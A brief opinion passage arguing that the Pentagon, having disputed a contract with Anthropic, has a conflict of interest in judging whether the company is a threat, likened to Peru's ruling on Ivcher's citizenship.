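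The Pentagon should have no vote on penalties for companies that refuse its terms. As Anthropic's customer, it argued with the company over a contract and then decided whether the company was a threat. Peru's government had a similar conflict of interest when it ruled on the citizenship of Ivcher, whose channel it wanted. A department that buys AI can report a danger like anyone else, but someone without a stake in the contract should decide what to do about it.
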